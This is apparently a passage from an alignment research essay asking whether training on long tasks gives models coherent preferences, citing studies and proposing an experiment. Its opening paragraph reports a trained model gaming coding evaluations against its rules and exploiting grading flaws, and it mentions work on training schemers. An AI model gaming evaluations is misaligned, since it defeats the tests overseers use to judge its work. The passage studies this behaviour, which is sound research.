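The same training also taught the model to game evaluations in coding tasks, even though its rules always prohibited this. On short writing tasks with an obvious flaw in the grading, it still exploited the flaw less often than the original gpt-oss-20b did. Reward in one context changed the model's behavior more there than elsewhere, as one would expect if training adjusts habits for particular kinds of task.

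*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) measured preference coherence at several stages of training and found that earlier stages lowered it and reinforcement learning lowered it little further. The measure comes from *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). A model chooses which of two people, places, objects or ideas it feels more positively about, and a utility is fitted to each item. The score is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing the first item, so a pair contributes 0 when P = 0.5 and 0.8 when P = 0.9. Every question has the same wording, so a model could score close to 1 and still rank the items differently if the question were rephrased. The training was also about behavior under oversight, not about finishing long tasks.

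*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) used a relevant kind of training but did not measure preferences. It trained an open model on long office tasks, and the model improved on five other sets of tasks, including two in software engineering, which the training had not covered. In both office work and coding, the trained model set its immediate goals more carefully, kept to them while repairing mistakes and checked its results against evidence. The paper cautions that some of the improvement may come from the model trying harder to finish. These working habits would help with almost any goal, and their spread resembles the spread of DeLoop's aversion to repeated calls more than the spread of a particular aim.

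Researchers could fill this gap with existing methods. They could save a model before and after training it on long tasks, and train another copy on short tasks for the same length of time. They could then offer all three versions the same pairs of outcomes, varying the wording and order, both in conversation and partway through a task, and carry out whichever outcome the model chose. Including a "no preference" option would help keep indifference from being mistaken for a reversed preference.

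Suppose the original model reverses 20% of its rankings between contexts, and training raises its success rate on long tasks from 30% to 80%. If pressure against thrashing produces a coherent utility function, reversals should fall well below 20%, and further than in the copy trained on short tasks. If it produces plan commitment, reversals should stay near 20% despite the higher success rate. A fall limited to outcomes that affected training scores would be weaker support for a coherent utility function, because the model might only have learned what graders wanted in those tasks.
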